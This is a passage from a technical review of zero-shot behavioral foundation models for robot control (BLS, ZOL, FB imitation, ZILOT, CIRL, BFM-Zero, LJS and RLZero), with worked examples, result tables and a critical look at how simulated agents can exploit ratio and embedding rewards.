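Even a good set of policies is of little use if the system picks the wrong one. Least squares fits the reward across all sampled states, most of which may be irrelevant to the task. For example, 1% of the samples might be at a goal that earns a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0.

| State | Share of samples | True reward | Features | Reward under least squares, z = (0.31, 0.01) | Reward under z = (0.83, 0.56) |
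|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1% | 1 | (1, 1) | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Dead end | 1% | 0 | (1.5, 0) | 0.46 | 1.2 |
| Elsewhere | 98% | 0 | (0, 1) | 0.01 | 0.6 |

Least squares keeps the second number in z close to zero, because raising it would add a small error to 98% of the samples. But this makes the dead end look better than the goal, so the agent goes there. The other vector ranks the goal first and so leads to a better policy, although its reconstruction is less accurate. Even when it is multiplied by the positive number that minimizes its error, which does not change the best policy, its mean squared error is 0.0094, compared with 0.0069 for least squares.

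Tu and colleagues bound the return lost by using a reconstructed reward. The loss is at most the largest error in that reward times the difference between the successor measures of the resulting policy and the best policy. Least squares addresses only the first factor. The second is unknown because it depends on the best policy, which the agent is trying to find.

Their method, *BLS*, uses the ranking of rewards as a substitute. It divides the sampled states into a high-reward set G and a low-reward set N, starts from the least-squares vector and minimizes

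$$\log\sum_{s\in G} e^{-\phi(s)^\top z} + \log\sum_{s\in N} e^{\phi(s)^\top z} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\phi(s)^\top z - \phi(s)^\top z_{\text{LS}})^2\big].$$

The first term mainly raises the lowest reconstructed rewards in G, and the second lowers the highest ones in N. The third keeps the new rewards close to the least-squares ones. In the example, minimizing the first two terms with Tu and colleagues' scaling gives the vector in the last column. The adjustment takes 500 gradient steps and about a second, and does not change the pretrained networks.

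| OGBench tasks | Features | Least squares | BLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze (antmaze-mn) | FB | 77.5% | 88.8% |
| Large maze (antmaze-ls) | FB | 51.5% | 45.7% |
| Moving one cube | TD-JEPA | 20.3% | 55.9% |
| Average of nine domains | FB | 40.8% | 44.8% |
| Average of nine domains | TD-JEPA | 32.6% | 45.3% |
| Average of nine domains | HILP | 31.1% | 39.1% |

HILP learns features whose distances reflect how long it takes to get from one state to another. With BLS, it did about as well as an agent that was trained directly to reach goals from the same kind of features and averaged 37.7%. TD-JEPA also no longer trailed FB when it used BLS, so some of a feature set's apparent weakness may come from how the system chooses z.

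Likewise, too many features may be as harmful as too few if the regression cannot use them. With HILP on the medium maze, least squares succeeded 74.3% of the time with 50 features but only 9.2% with 500, given the same number of reward samples. BLS succeeded between about 80% and 88% of the time at every feature count tested.

On a simulated humanoid, BLS improved performance on 42 of 45 tasks whose rewards vary from step to step. It raised the average score from 0.496 with least squares to 0.648, where 1 is expert performance. Least squares is a weak baseline there, since a weighted regression that gives high-reward states more influence scored 0.613 without BLS. Starting BLS from the weighted solution raised that to 0.700, and this gain is a better measure of what BLS adds.

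BLS does not guarantee that a better ranking leads to a better policy, as the large maze shows. The best λ also depends on the task, with small values suiting rewards that are zero almost everywhere and large values suiting rewards that vary everywhere.

### Estimating returns from stored data

Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, search for z by estimating each policy's return instead. Their method, ZOL, uses the fact that FB already contains a density ratio between the policy's occupancy and the data:

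$$\frac{\rho_{\pi_z}(x)}{\rho_{\text{data}}(x)} \approx (1-\gamma)\,W_z^\top B(x), \qquad W_z = \mathbb{E}_{\text{starts}}\big[F(s_0,a_0,z)\big].$$

Weighting the recorded rewards by this ratio estimates the return of π_z without new trials. On its own, the estimate would just repeat FB's prediction, including its errors. ZOL therefore forces the ratios to be positive, makes them average 1, and penalizes policies that rely on a few heavily weighted samples or move far from the initial z.

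Asadulaev and colleagues report consistent gains from ZOL on three benchmarks. But in Tu and colleagues' OGBench tests with FB features, ZOL averaged 40.2% success, about the same as least squares. It raised success from 7.6% to 33.5% on tasks with several household objects and lowered it from 69.9% to 51.9% in one of the medium mazes.

If the user can name a goal state, using B(goal) as the task vector works better than going through a reward. On 50 target poses for the humanoid, B(goal) succeeded 50.0% of the time, compared with 14.4% for least squares on a reward for closeness to the pose. Refining B(goal) with BLS raised success only to 51.6%.

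## Turning a demonstration into a policy without further training

A behavioral foundation model calculates a task vector from a reward, but a demonstration doesn't include a reward. Sikchi and colleagues derive one by rewriting the divergence between the learner's occupancy and the demonstrator's. After one further simplification, the task vector is the average of the model's features over the demonstrated states.

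### Why an average can be enough

Let ρ_data be the share of each state in the pretraining data. Inserting it into the reverse KL divergence splits the divergence in two:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_E) = \mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_{\text{data}}) - \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[r(s)], \qquad r(s) = \log\frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho_{\text{data}}(s)}.$$

The learner therefore gets closer to the demonstrator by earning a high average reward r without moving too far from the data. SMODICE starts from the same split, but it trains a new value function and policy for every demonstration. A pretrained model only has to convert r into a task vector, z = E_data[r(s)φ(s)], where the features φ are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of 1.

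Theorem 1 in the RLZero paper presents this vector as the minimizer of an upper bound on the divergence. However, the proof drops the KL term before solving for z, on the grounds that the pretrained policies choose only actions in the data. This is only partly true, because FB can overestimate the value of actions outside the data and choose them.

The log ratio also requires a discriminator for every demonstration. Sikchi and colleagues avoid this by using the ratio itself as the reward:

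$$z = \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\!\left[\frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho_{\text{data}}(s)}\,\phi(s)\right] = \sum_s \rho_E(s)\,\phi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[\phi(s)].$$

When the ratio replaces the log ratio, the data's shares cancel, so the system only has to run the demonstrated states through the feature network and average the results. Sikchi and colleagues call this replacement a heuristic, since the KL divergence leads to the log ratio. It made almost no difference in their tests. GPT-4o compared videos of the resulting behavior with those of a baseline, and picked the discriminator version in 103 of 125 comparisons (82.4%) and the average in 104 of 125 (83.2%).

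Suppose there are four states, each with its own feature that is 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, and the data cover the states equally.

| State | Demonstrator's share | Data's share | Ratio reward | Log-ratio reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −∞ |

The average feature is z = (0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0), which matches the demonstrator's shares. Least squares on the ratio reward gives (2, 1, 1, 0), which is four times z but leads to the same policy.

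The log version has no finite task vector here, because the demonstrator never visits state 4. A trained discriminator would give state 4 an arbitrary finite reward, such as −6.9 if D is 0.001 or −9.2 if D is 0.0001. Either value would dominate the task vector, so the agent would mainly try to avoid state 4.

Without the KL term, the reward in this example can favor a policy that doesn't match the demonstrator. If the agent can stay in state 1, it earns a ratio reward of 2 per step by doing so, while a perfect copy of the demonstrator earns only 1.5. The log-ratio reward has the same flaw, at 0.69 against 0.35. Restoring the KL term would correct this, because the penalty is 1.39 for staying in state 1 and only 0.35 for the demonstrator's mix of states. The divergence is then 0.69 for staying and zero for copying the demonstrator. The average feature therefore directs the agent toward the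 demonstrator's states, but the resulting policy may not divide its time among them as the demonstrator does.

### Several ways to imitate with one pretrained model

Pirotta, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Imitation via Behavior Foundation Models*, had already used the averaging formula as one of several imitation methods that use the same FB model. They tested these methods on 21 tasks with a maze, a two-legged walker, a cheetah-like runner and a four-legged body. The FB models learned from data collected by an RND exploration program, and the demonstrators were policies trained on each task's true reward. Each method received one demonstration. The score is the imitator's return as a percentage of the demonstrator's.

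| Method | How it gets a policy | Score | Time per demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB, averaging | Averages B over the demonstrated states | 68.8% | Under 5 seconds |
| FB, regularized averaging | Uses ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_data) as the reward | 68.5% | – |
| FB, cloning | Searches for the z that makes the demonstrated actions most likely | 68.2% | 1 minute |
| FB, Bellman matching | Searches for the z whose predictions fit the demonstrated transitions | 59.1% | 4 minutes |
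| FB, feature matching | Searches for the z that should collect the same features | 50.9% | – |
| FB, goal following | Aims at the state 10 steps ahead in the demonstration | 76.6% | – |
| Goal-TD3 | Does the same with a policy pretrained to reach goals | 72.3% | – |
| TD3-IL | Trains a policy on a reward of 1 for demonstrated samples and 0 for others | 70.0% | 7 hours 3 minutes |
| Ordinary cloning | Trains a new policy on the demonstrated actions | 30.9% | 3 hours 14 minutes |
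| DemoDICE | Matches distributions using stored data | 11.9% | 12 hours 59 minutes |
| IQ-Learn | Trains a new soft Q-function | 11.2% | – |

Averaging did about as well as TD3-IL, the best method that trained a new policy, but took seconds instead of seven hours, not counting pretraining. Cloning scored more than twice as high when it used the pretrained model. A new network can fit one demonstration in many ways that fail elsewhere. Each FB policy should be approximately optimal for some reward, which rules out most of those fits.

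DemoDICE and IQ-Learn did much worse here than their original results suggest. Pirotta and colleagues attribute this to such methods strongly favoring behavior in the stored data, which came from exploration. These methods did much better when the stored data included good behavior. The comparison is therefore fair for someone who has only exploratory data, but it provides little evidence of how the methods would rank with better data.

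Regularized averaging sets each state's reward to the probability that a perfect discriminator would assign to that state. In the four-state example, the rewards are 0.67, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which are closer together than the plain ratios. The system can calculate the task vector from averages of B and its products, so it still needs no discriminator.

Feature matching is closer to the definition of distribution matching, but it scored lower than averaging, and much of the gap came from the maze. For each demonstrated state, it compares the features the demonstrator collected afterward with those F predicts for the policy. The search started from the averaging solution, so on these tasks the additional matching made the policies worse overall. One possible reason is that the search relies on F's predictions and can choose a policy that appears to match only because those predictions are wrong.

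However, comparing from every demonstrated state can reveal differences that averaging hides. Pirotta and colleagues give an example with two states, where one policy keeps swapping between them and the other stays put. The policies have the same occupancy when averaged over both starting states, but differ from any single starting state. The averaging formula therefore cannot tell them apart, just as state matching could not on the ring. This problem did not arise for the simulated bodies because their states include velocities. When states lack velocities, developers could pretrain B on pairs of successive states.

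Goal following keeps the demonstration's order by changing z at every step. In a separate test, the walker had to hold a sequence of yoga poses for 100 steps each, which no fixed policy can do. Goal following averaged 49.5 and Goal-TD3 50.8, while Goal-GPT, a transformer pretrained to predict actions from a future state, averaged 17.6. But goal following can copy only one demonstration at a time and has no goals left once the demonstration ends. Its small lead on the main tasks also disappeared when the agent and the demonstrator started from different states.

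Pirotta and colleagues point out that an imperfect FB model may fall short of the demonstrator even with unlimited demonstrations.

### Human motion in pretraining

Exploration programs rarely find useful movements for complicated bodies. Sikchi and colleagues saw this with Stickman, a simplified humanoid, and had to add data from agents trained on running and standing rewards. *FB-CPR* (Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2025) instead uses motion capture, which records people's movements. *BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to a real robot.

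FB-CPR trains in a simulator and collects its own experience as it learns, so it doesn't need a dataset that covers the whole environment in advance. It also brings the discriminator back, but only during pretraining:

1. For each recorded human motion, average B over its states to get a task vector.
2. Run the policy in the simulator with various task vectors.
3. Train a discriminator to tell human states paired with their motion's vector from the agent's states paired with the vector it was following.
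4. Reward the policy with D/(1−D), in addition to the value that FB assigns to its actions.

The averaging formula therefore helps shape the policies it is later used to select. A task vector calculated from a dance should give a policy that moves like the dancer, because the discriminator has penalized other movements under that vector. But the policy no longer maximizes only the reward that z represents, so FB's guarantee of optimality no longer applies directly.

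BFM-Zero runs on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. The real robot cannot measure everything available in simulation, so its policy receives joint positions, joint velocities, rotation and the direction of gravity, along with earlier readings and actions. During training, F, B and the other networks that evaluate the policy also receive the simulator's full state. Li and colleagues randomized masses, friction, sensor noise and other physical details, and penalized movements that could damage the robot. The motion data came from LAFAN1, a set of 40 recordings, each several minutes long.

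These changes reduced performance in simulation. The ideal version had access to the full state and was both trained and run under fixed physics. The version for the real robot had a 2.5% larger error than the ideal version when tracking recorded motions and a 10.7% larger error when reaching poses. Its average return on tasks specified by rewards was 25.9% lower, at 221.9 instead of 299.3. Moving the robot version to a second simulator changed each of the three results by less than 7%.

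Rewards were the least reliable kind of prompt. Calculating z from a reward requires a sample of training states, and a new sample gives a slightly different vector. Li and colleagues examined two movement commands closely, and for one of them, a few of these vectors led to very poor behavior. Goals and demonstrations do not have this problem, because the system applies B directly to the states the user supplies.

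On the real robot, one model tracked walking, dancing, fighting and sports movements without further training. For tracking, the system recalculates z at each step from the next few frames of the recording. When people kicked or pushed the robot, or pulled it to the ground, it recovered and returned to its target pose. These tests were mostly qualitative, without success rates or a comparison with other controllers.

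A search over z could also partly overcome the model's limits. With an extra 4 kg attached to its torso, the robot lost its balance and hit something within 5 seconds when given the vector for standing on one leg. Li and colleagues then searched for a better vector with the *cross-entropy method* (CEM), which tries many random variations, keeps the best and samples new ones around them. The resulting vector kept the robot balanced for over 15 seconds, with the networks unchanged. In another test, optimizing a sequence of vectors for a leap under altered friction reduced the tracking error by about 29%.

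### Planning with a world model

A user who wants a robot arm to move a cube may care about only a few of the cube's positions, so the demonstration can leave out the exact timing and most of the state. *Zero-Shot Offline Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) presents *ZILOT*, a method designed for such demonstrations. An agent that pursues the positions one at a time may throw the cube at the first target because that is fastest, and then be unable to reach the cube to move it to the second.

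ZILOT pretrains a *world model* on stored data, which predicts the next state after an action. From the same data it learns to estimate how many steps it takes to get from a state to a goal, and from one goal to the next. The second estimate determines how many of the demonstrated goals each plan should cover. ZILOT then plans at every step:

1. Propose several sequences of future actions and predict the states that each would lead to.
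2. Estimate the number of steps between every predicted or already visited state and every demonstrated goal.
3. Pair states with goals at the lowest total cost, which approximates the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions.
4. Improve the sequences with the lowest totals, then carry out the first action of the best one and plan again.

States already visited count toward the match, so an agent that stays at one goal leaves the others without a close match. Rupf and colleagues compared ZILOT with FB averaging and with a planner that used the same world model but pursued one goal at a time. The table gives the average percentage of goals that each method reached in the right order.

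| Environment | FB averaging | One goal at a time | ZILOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing a cube | 25% | 52% | 72% |
| Pushing a cube | 29% | 61% | 75% |
| Sliding a cube on a large table | 24% | 45% | 70% |
| Running and flipping (HalfCheetah) | 52% | 71% | 82% |
| Maze | 36% | 100% | 94% |

The advantage over the other planner was largest on the slippery table, where the arm could easily lose the cube. In the maze, where a careless move is easy to correct, the agent reached slightly more goals by aiming at one at a time.

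Rupf and colleagues suspect that FB scores low because it does badly with small datasets and because its additive reward lets the agent settle in the state that the demonstrator visited most. The second problem is the flaw in the four-state example, and it is more likely here than in Pirotta and colleagues' tests, because a list of cube positions contains no velocities and averaging the positions loses their order. The main comparison also leaves out FB goal following, the strongest FB method in the earlier tests, which would at least have kept the goals in order.

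ZILOT's weakness is its world model, whose predictions get worse further into the future. On the slippery table, looking fewer than 16 steps ahead quickly lowered ZILOT's performance toward the other planner's, and looking further ahead did not improve it. ZILOT also has to plan throughout the task, whereas FB averaging finishes its extra calculation before the agent moves.

### Inferring a single goal

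*Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach, 2026) presents CIRL, a method that assumes a single goal state can represent what the demonstrator was trying to do. During pretraining, the agent chooses goals from states it has rarely visited and practices reaching them. It also trains a second network to infer the goal from a trajectory. Given a demonstration, this network estimates the goal and the agent's policy heads for it, with no further training or trials.

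The method's main claim concerns how to weigh the evidence for each goal. If the demonstrator chooses actions that earn reward but are otherwise as random as possible, the probability of goal g given a demonstration τ is

$$p(g\mid\tau) \;\propto\; p(g)\,\exp\Big(\sum_t r_g(s_t,a_t) - \log Z_g\Big).$$

The sum is the reward that the demonstration earns for goal g, and Z_g reflects the reward that trajectories in general would earn for g. Z_g is large for goals that are easy to reach, so reaching such a goal is weak evidence that the demonstrator wanted to reach it.

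Suppose a demonstration passes a busy doorway and ends at a remote desk, and the two goals are equally likely beforehand. The demonstration earns a reward of 2 for the doorway and 1.5 for the desk, and log Z is 1.8 for the doorway and 0.5 for the desk. Subtracting log Z from each reward gives scores of 0.2 and 1.0, so the desk is about 2.2 times as likely as the doorway, even though its reward is lower.

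Wantlin and colleagues argue that FB imitation systematically misidentifies the demonstrator's policy because it leaves out Z_g. The objection is strongest when the demonstrator had a goal and passed through other states only to reach it. It matters less if the user wants the agent to reproduce the whole movement, such as a dance, because the states along the way are then part of the task.

Wantlin and colleagues report that CIRL outperformed earlier zero-shot imitation methods on control tasks, including some whose rewards do not specify a goal. The assumption still excludes behavior that no single state describes. The demonstrator who keeps moving clockwise around the ring has no final position, and an agent sent to any one position would not reproduce the motion. For complex tasks such as cooking, they suggest several subgoals or a richer description of the state. A known construction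 can turn any reward into a goal by enlarging the state space, but they note that designing the enlarged space may be difficult.

### Behavior that a prompt cannot reach

When a prompt fails, the pretrained family may lack the behavior, or the prompt may be unable to describe it. Swaminathan, Sood and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Jacobian Steer*, found evidence of the second problem in BFM-Zero. Although BFM-Zero had never trained with objects, they looked for ways to make the frozen G1 model climb over a hurdle, lift a shutter and pass underneath, and open a door using a cube held in its hands.

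Rewards cannot specify these tasks because BFM-Zero's backward function B depends only on the robot's body, so no average of B can distinguish a raised shutter from a closed one. The same limitation applied to the cup that a robot had to keep upright, but here the policies could perform tasks that the features could not represent.

Latent Jacobian Steer (LJS) finds a sequence of task vectors by trial and error in a simulator. People first describe the task as a series of physical results, such as getting both palms under the shutter and then lifting it. LJS uses CEM to propose changes Δu to the 29 joint targets, since it is easier to move a hand toward an object that way than by changing the 256 numbers in z at random. It converts each proposal into a change in z:

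$$\Delta z = J^\top\big(JJ^\top + \lambda^2 I\big)^{-1}\Delta u,$$

where J, the *Jacobian*, describes how the policy's joint targets respond to small changes in z. The constant λ prevents extreme changes when the response is weak. With a single joint and a response of 0.01, moving the joint by 1 would otherwise require changing z by 100, but λ = 0.1 limits the change to about 1. LJS simulates 1,024 candidates for 40 control steps each, runs the best for 20 steps and repeats.

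The frozen policy still produces every movement, so it keeps its balance and coordination. The table shows how many of ten runs completed each task with this method, with CEM applied to z itself, and with CEM applied to corrections of the joint targets.

| Task | LJS | Search over z | Corrections to joint targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurdle | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Shutter | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Door with cube | 10 | 6 | 0 |
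| All three, with retries and randomized physics | 30 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

Searching over z rarely got the robot's hands into position under the shutter. Correcting the joints directly could, but it upset the robot's balance. In the best run, the robot crawled under the shutter and did not stand up again.

Swaminathan and colleagues did not measure prompting as a baseline, but their results show that BFM-Zero's family of policies contains much more than its prompts can specify. A search over z completed 22 of 30 runs without the Jacobian when allowed to retry, so much of the difficulty is in knowing which vectors to try.

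LJS changes no weights, but it is not zero-shot in the same sense as averaging, because each task needs its own setup. Each requires a simulator with access to exact contacts and positions, and the researchers spent up to five hours per task defining the physical results. The search usually took a few minutes. It produces a sequence of vectors for one simulated situation, so a robot would need a further policy to use it. Swaminathan and colleagues trained such a policy on a single LJS climb onto a 0.75-meter table. The policy succeeded in 96% of simulated trials with varied tables, physics and sensor readings, but they have not yet tried it on a real robot.

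## Turning an instruction into a policy with RLZero

A behavioral foundation model can work from a demonstration, a goal state or a reward, but people usually describe a task in words. RLZero generates a demonstration from those words. It makes a short video of what they describe, finds recorded states that look like the video's frames, and averages those states' features to get a task vector. Sikchi and colleagues call these steps *imagine*, *project* and *imitate*. They tested it on instructions such as "do lunges" for Walker, a simulated two-legged body that moves in a vertical plane.

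### Imagine: from a sentence to a video

RLZero takes the design of its video generator from GenRL, which trains a new policy for every instruction. Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2024) wanted the generator to learn without captions, because recordings of robots rarely come with descriptions. They built it around InternVideo2, a model pretrained on video and text. InternVideo2 converts an eight-frame clip or a sentence into an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers, and is meant to give similar embeddings to a clip and a sentence that describes it.

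The generator trains only on recordings of the simulated body. InternVideo2 computes an embedding of each clip, and a network called the connector learns to use this embedding to predict the internal states that GenRL's world model assigns to the clip. A decoder turns those states back into images. When a user types "do lunges", the connector receives the sentence's embedding instead of a clip's, and the decoder turns the predicted states into a new video. Because both networks have trained only on Walker, the video shows Walker, rather than a person, doing lunges.

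In practice, InternVideo2 places sentences and videos in somewhat separate regions, so a connector trained on video embeddings handles text badly. GenRL therefore adds an *aligner*, a network trained to recover video embeddings from noisy copies. GenRL then treats a sentence's embedding as a noisy video embedding. Without the aligner, GenRL's average score across five simulated environments fell from 0.76 to 0.17, on a scale where random behavior scores 0 and an expert scores 1.

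### Project: from video frames to recorded states

RLZero's generator produces 32 frames of 64 by 64 pixels. The pretrained policies cannot use these images, because Walker's model takes 24 joint positions and velocities as input. The frames may also be blurry or show a pose that the body cannot reach. RLZero replaces each frame with the most similar moment in the pretraining data, where every image has a recorded state. It measures similarity with SigLIP, a pretrained model that embeds images and text:

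1. Before any instruction arrives, embed the images from all 5 million recorded transitions.
2. For each generated frame, form a stack from that frame and the two before it, repeating the first frame where necessary.
3. Compare the stack's embeddings with those of every run of three consecutive recorded frames.
4. Retrieve the joint positions and velocities recorded with the best match.

The search uses stacks of three frames because a single image of Walker halfway through a lunge does not show whether it is going down or coming up. Three frames show the direction, so the retrieved state includes velocities that match it. For a 32-frame video, the search makes about 160 million comparisons and takes most of the 25 seconds that RLZero needs. Sikchi and colleagues expect that a database designed for such searches would make this step much faster.

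### Imitate: from recorded states to a policy

The 32 retrieved states may come from 32 unrelated episodes, and the body may be unable to pass through them in that order. RLZero therefore averages the backward features B over them, as in the previous section, instead of replaying them. This gives a task vector z of 128 numbers.

The policy π_z then runs for 1,000 steps. It chooses each action based on the current state, so unlike a fixed list of actions, it can react to a stumble.

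### How GenRL uses its video

GenRL also turns the sentence into a sequence of target states, but then trains a policy inside its world model to reach them. The reward at each step is the cosine similarity between the agent's state and the target for that step, so an agent that visits the right states in the wrong order loses reward.

A strict step-by-step comparison would penalize an agent for starting in the wrong position. If Stickman, the simplified humanoid, is lying on the ground when the user tells it to run, the eight-frame target may end before Stickman can stand up. GenRL therefore slides the target along the agent's trajectory to find where the two match best. Before that point, it compares the agent with the target's first state, and from then on it compares the agent with the target's states in order.

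Mazzaglia and colleagues tested GenRL and other methods on 14 tasks represented in the training data, scoring them by the tasks' true rewards. GenRL averaged 0.80. A similar system that used its world model to calculate embedding rewards averaged 0.70, and the best method without a world model averaged 0.41. The data included replay from agents trained on some of these tasks, and Mazzaglia and colleagues found that GenRL needed such data for more complex behavior. In RLZero's tests, GenRL had to learn from data that came mostly from exploration.

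### Results on 25 instructions

Sikchi and colleagues tested 25 instructions across four simulated bodies: Walker, the runner Cheetah, the four-legged Quadruped and Stickman. Each method produced a policy for each instruction with five random seeds, for 125 runs per method. GPT-4o, a language model that also accepts images, compared a video of each run with one from a base policy and chose the one that better fitted the instruction.

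The base policy learned from stored data with TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Its reward was the similarity between SigLIP's embeddings of the agent's images and of the instruction. Three other methods used similar rewards, based on images or video, with either TD3 or another algorithm, IQL. The table shows how many runs each method won against the base policy.

| Body | Runs | RLZero | GenRL | Image reward, IQL | Video reward, IQL | Video reward, TD3 |
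|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 35 | 32 | 29 | 25 | 23 | 13 |
| Quadruped | 30 | 24 | 24 | 13 | 11 | 17 |
| Cheetah | 30 | 24 | 21 | 19 | 16 | 9 |
| Stickman | 30 | 24 | 22 | 7 | 6 | 11 |
| All | 125 | 104 (83.2%) | 96 (76.8%) | 64 (51.2%) | 56 (44.8%) | 50 (40.0%) |
| Average matching return | – | 295 | 246 | 149 | 119 | 88 |

A policy as good as the base policy would win half the time against it, and the policies trained on embedding rewards did no better than that overall. RLZero and GenRL were clearly better. But a win only means that a run looked closer to the instruction than a weak alternative did, so RLZero's 83.2% win rate doesn't measure how often it completed its tasks.

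Sikchi and colleagues gave GPT-4o every eighth frame, up to 64 frames, so its judgments covered at most the first 512 of 1,000 steps. They randomized the order of the two videos to reduce bias. They relied on earlier work in which such models' judgments correlated with people's by up to 79.3%, and did not collect human ratings themselves.

They also chose instructions partly according to what the small video generator could handle. This is reasonable for testing the later steps, but it makes the results weak evidence of how RLZero would do with whatever a user typed.

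### How far RLZero leads GenRL

RLZero won eight more runs than GenRL, a lead of 6.4 percentage points. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 points, so the lead would be about 1.3 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. Runs of the same instruction are probably not independent, which makes the evidence even weaker.

RLZero did better on 10 instructions, GenRL on 6, and they tied on 9. Three of RLZero's eight extra wins came from the instruction for Walker to crawl like a worm, where GenRL lost all five runs. GPT-4o never compared the two directly, so the results do not show which would win a direct comparison.

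The choice of pretrained model made a larger difference. Sikchi and colleagues replaced FB with Proto Successor Measures, another way to pretrain a behavioral foundation model, and tested it on every body except Stickman. The win rate fell from 84.2% to 71.6%.

RLZero's clearest advantage is speed, though the usual comparison overstates it. Sikchi and colleagues report that GenRL takes three to five hours per instruction. That fits Mazzaglia and colleagues' figure of under five hours for 50,000 updates, but GenRL's training normally converges after 10,000. A version of GenRL that trains the policy without stored data often converges within 30 minutes. RLZero would still be about 70 times as fast as a 30-minute run.

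These times exclude pretraining. For each body, GenRL's world model, including the video generator, took about five days to train on one GPU. RLZero needs both a similar generator and a behavioral foundation model.

### How much supervision remains

Sikchi and colleagues describe RLZero as needing no supervision in the environment, by which they mean no captions and no demonstrations of the tested tasks. For Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped, all the data came from the RND exploration program. For Stickman, 2 million of the 12 million transitions came from agents trained on hand-written rewards. The main text lists the rewarded tasks as walking and running, but the appendix lists them as running and standing.

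None of the six Stickman instructions asked for any of these behaviors, and the other methods used the same data, so the replay probably does not explain how RLZero performed compared with them. But anyone using RLZero with a complicated body may still have to write some rewards, because when data cover the environment poorly, FB models tend to collapse to a few policies that do badly on the tasks people care about (*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, 2025, the paper on FB-CPR).

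### Starting from a video of someone else

If the user already has a video, RLZero can skip the first step. The person or animal in it doesn't need to have the same body as the agent, because SigLIP can match a human pose to a similar one in the agent's data. Sikchi and colleagues tried 17 clips from YouTube or AI video tools, ten on Stickman and seven on a 3D humanoid with 69 action dimensions. For the humanoid, they used a published FB-CPR model trained on motion capture of people.

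The researchers compared RLZero with SMODICE, which trained a new policy for every clip using the same retrieved states. GPT-4o preferred RLZero in 40 of 50 runs on Stickman and all 35 on the humanoid. The humanoid result is hard to interpret because the researchers did not have the FB-CPR model's pretraining data. SMODICE presumably had to learn from other recordings, while RLZero benefited from the motion capture.

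The clips also make the task easier for an averaging method. Judging by their descriptions, 14 of the 17 center on a single pose, such as a plank, the splits or a cat's handstand, and averaging loses little information about a pose that the agent only has to hold. The other three are running, a cartwheel and crunches, all on the humanoid.

### Skipping the video

Sikchi and colleagues also tested a way to go straight from a sentence to a task vector on Walker, without generating or searching for images. They ran the pretrained model with random task vectors and cut the resulting videos into eight-frame clips. They then embedded each clip with InternVideo2 and trained a small network to predict a task vector from the embedding. When a user types an instruction, the sentence's embedding passes through GenRL's aligner and then into the network.

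The researchers trained this network to predict the average of B over the states in each clip, rather than the vector that produced the clip. Different rewards can have the same best policy, so very different vectors can produce the same movement. If those vectors were the targets, the network would have to learn several answers for one input. Averaging B gives a single vector for each set of states.

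This shortcut won 23 of 35 runs (65.7%), compared with 32 (91.4%) for the full system. It won every run for lying down, lunges and cartwheels, but only one of five for running and none for crawling. An eight-frame clip from a random policy may rarely look like proper running, though we can't tell from this experiment whether the training clips or the aligner caused the errors. Skipping the video also means a user can't check what the system is about to imitate.

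### Whether matching avoids reward hacking

*Reward hacking* happens when an agent earns a high reward without doing what its designer wanted. This can easily happen with an embedding reward, because training favors any behavior that the embedding model scores too highly. Sikchi and colleagues argue that RLZero avoids the problem because imitation "admits a unique solution that matches the imagined behavior".

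In RLZero, SigLIP only selects states from a fixed dataset, and the policy never trains on its scores, so the policy cannot search for new poses that SigLIP overrates. Embedding scores can also be a poor measure of how well behavior matches an instruction. When Sikchi and colleagues measured the similarity between each finished video and its instruction, the agents trained with IQL on video rewards averaged 0.936 and RLZero averaged 0.933, although RLZero won nearly twice as many of GPT-4o's comparisons. The researchers noted that the score was often high even for behavior quite unlike the instruction. Like RLZero, GenRL avoids much of this weakness by following a generated video.

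The claim of a unique solution is harder to defend because RLZero matches only states, and agents that move in opposite directions around the ring of 12 positions have the same state occupancy. Retrieved velocities help distinguish such cases, but they don't preserve the order of a longer sequence, such as sitting down, waving and standing up.

The pretrained family may also lack the matching policy, because FB's policies are essentially deterministic. When Bagatella and colleagues tested imitation of a random demonstrator in their simple two-dimensional environment, FB scored 0.77 and soft FB 0.83.

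A more basic problem, already seen in the four-state example, is that an agent can earn more of the ratio reward, ρ_E/ρ_data, by staying in one state than by copying the demonstrator. If the pretraining data is uneven, the agent can even favor a pose that fills only a small part of the video. Suppose the instruction is "take a bow", and the video shows the agent upright in 24 of its 32 frames and bent over in 8. In the pretraining data, the agent is upright 10% of the time and bent over 1%.

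| Behavior | Time upright | Time bent over | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying upright | 100% | 0% | 7.5 |
| Copying the video's proportions | 75% | 25% | 11.9 |
| Staying bent over | 0% | 100% | 25 |

The reward is 0.75/0.10 = 7.5 for being upright and 0.25/0.01 = 25 for being bent over. If the model's features can express this reward and the body can hold the pose, the best policy is to bend over and stay bent over, even though the video shows the agent upright most of the time. This is ordinary reward hacking of a reward that RLZero calculated itself.

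Many movements don't have this problem because the agent cannot stay in their most rewarding states. A walking agent cannot maintain its forward velocity without moving its legs, so it must keep walking to collect the reward. This may be why RLZero won all five runs when told to walk or run like a human.

The same example shows why the matching return in the results table is a poor second measure. The return also uses the ratio reward, with a discriminator estimating the ratio, so an agent that stays bent over would score more than twice as much as a perfect copy. RLZero had a higher return than GenRL on 19 of 25 instructions, but this only shows that it collected more of the reward it used to choose its task vector.

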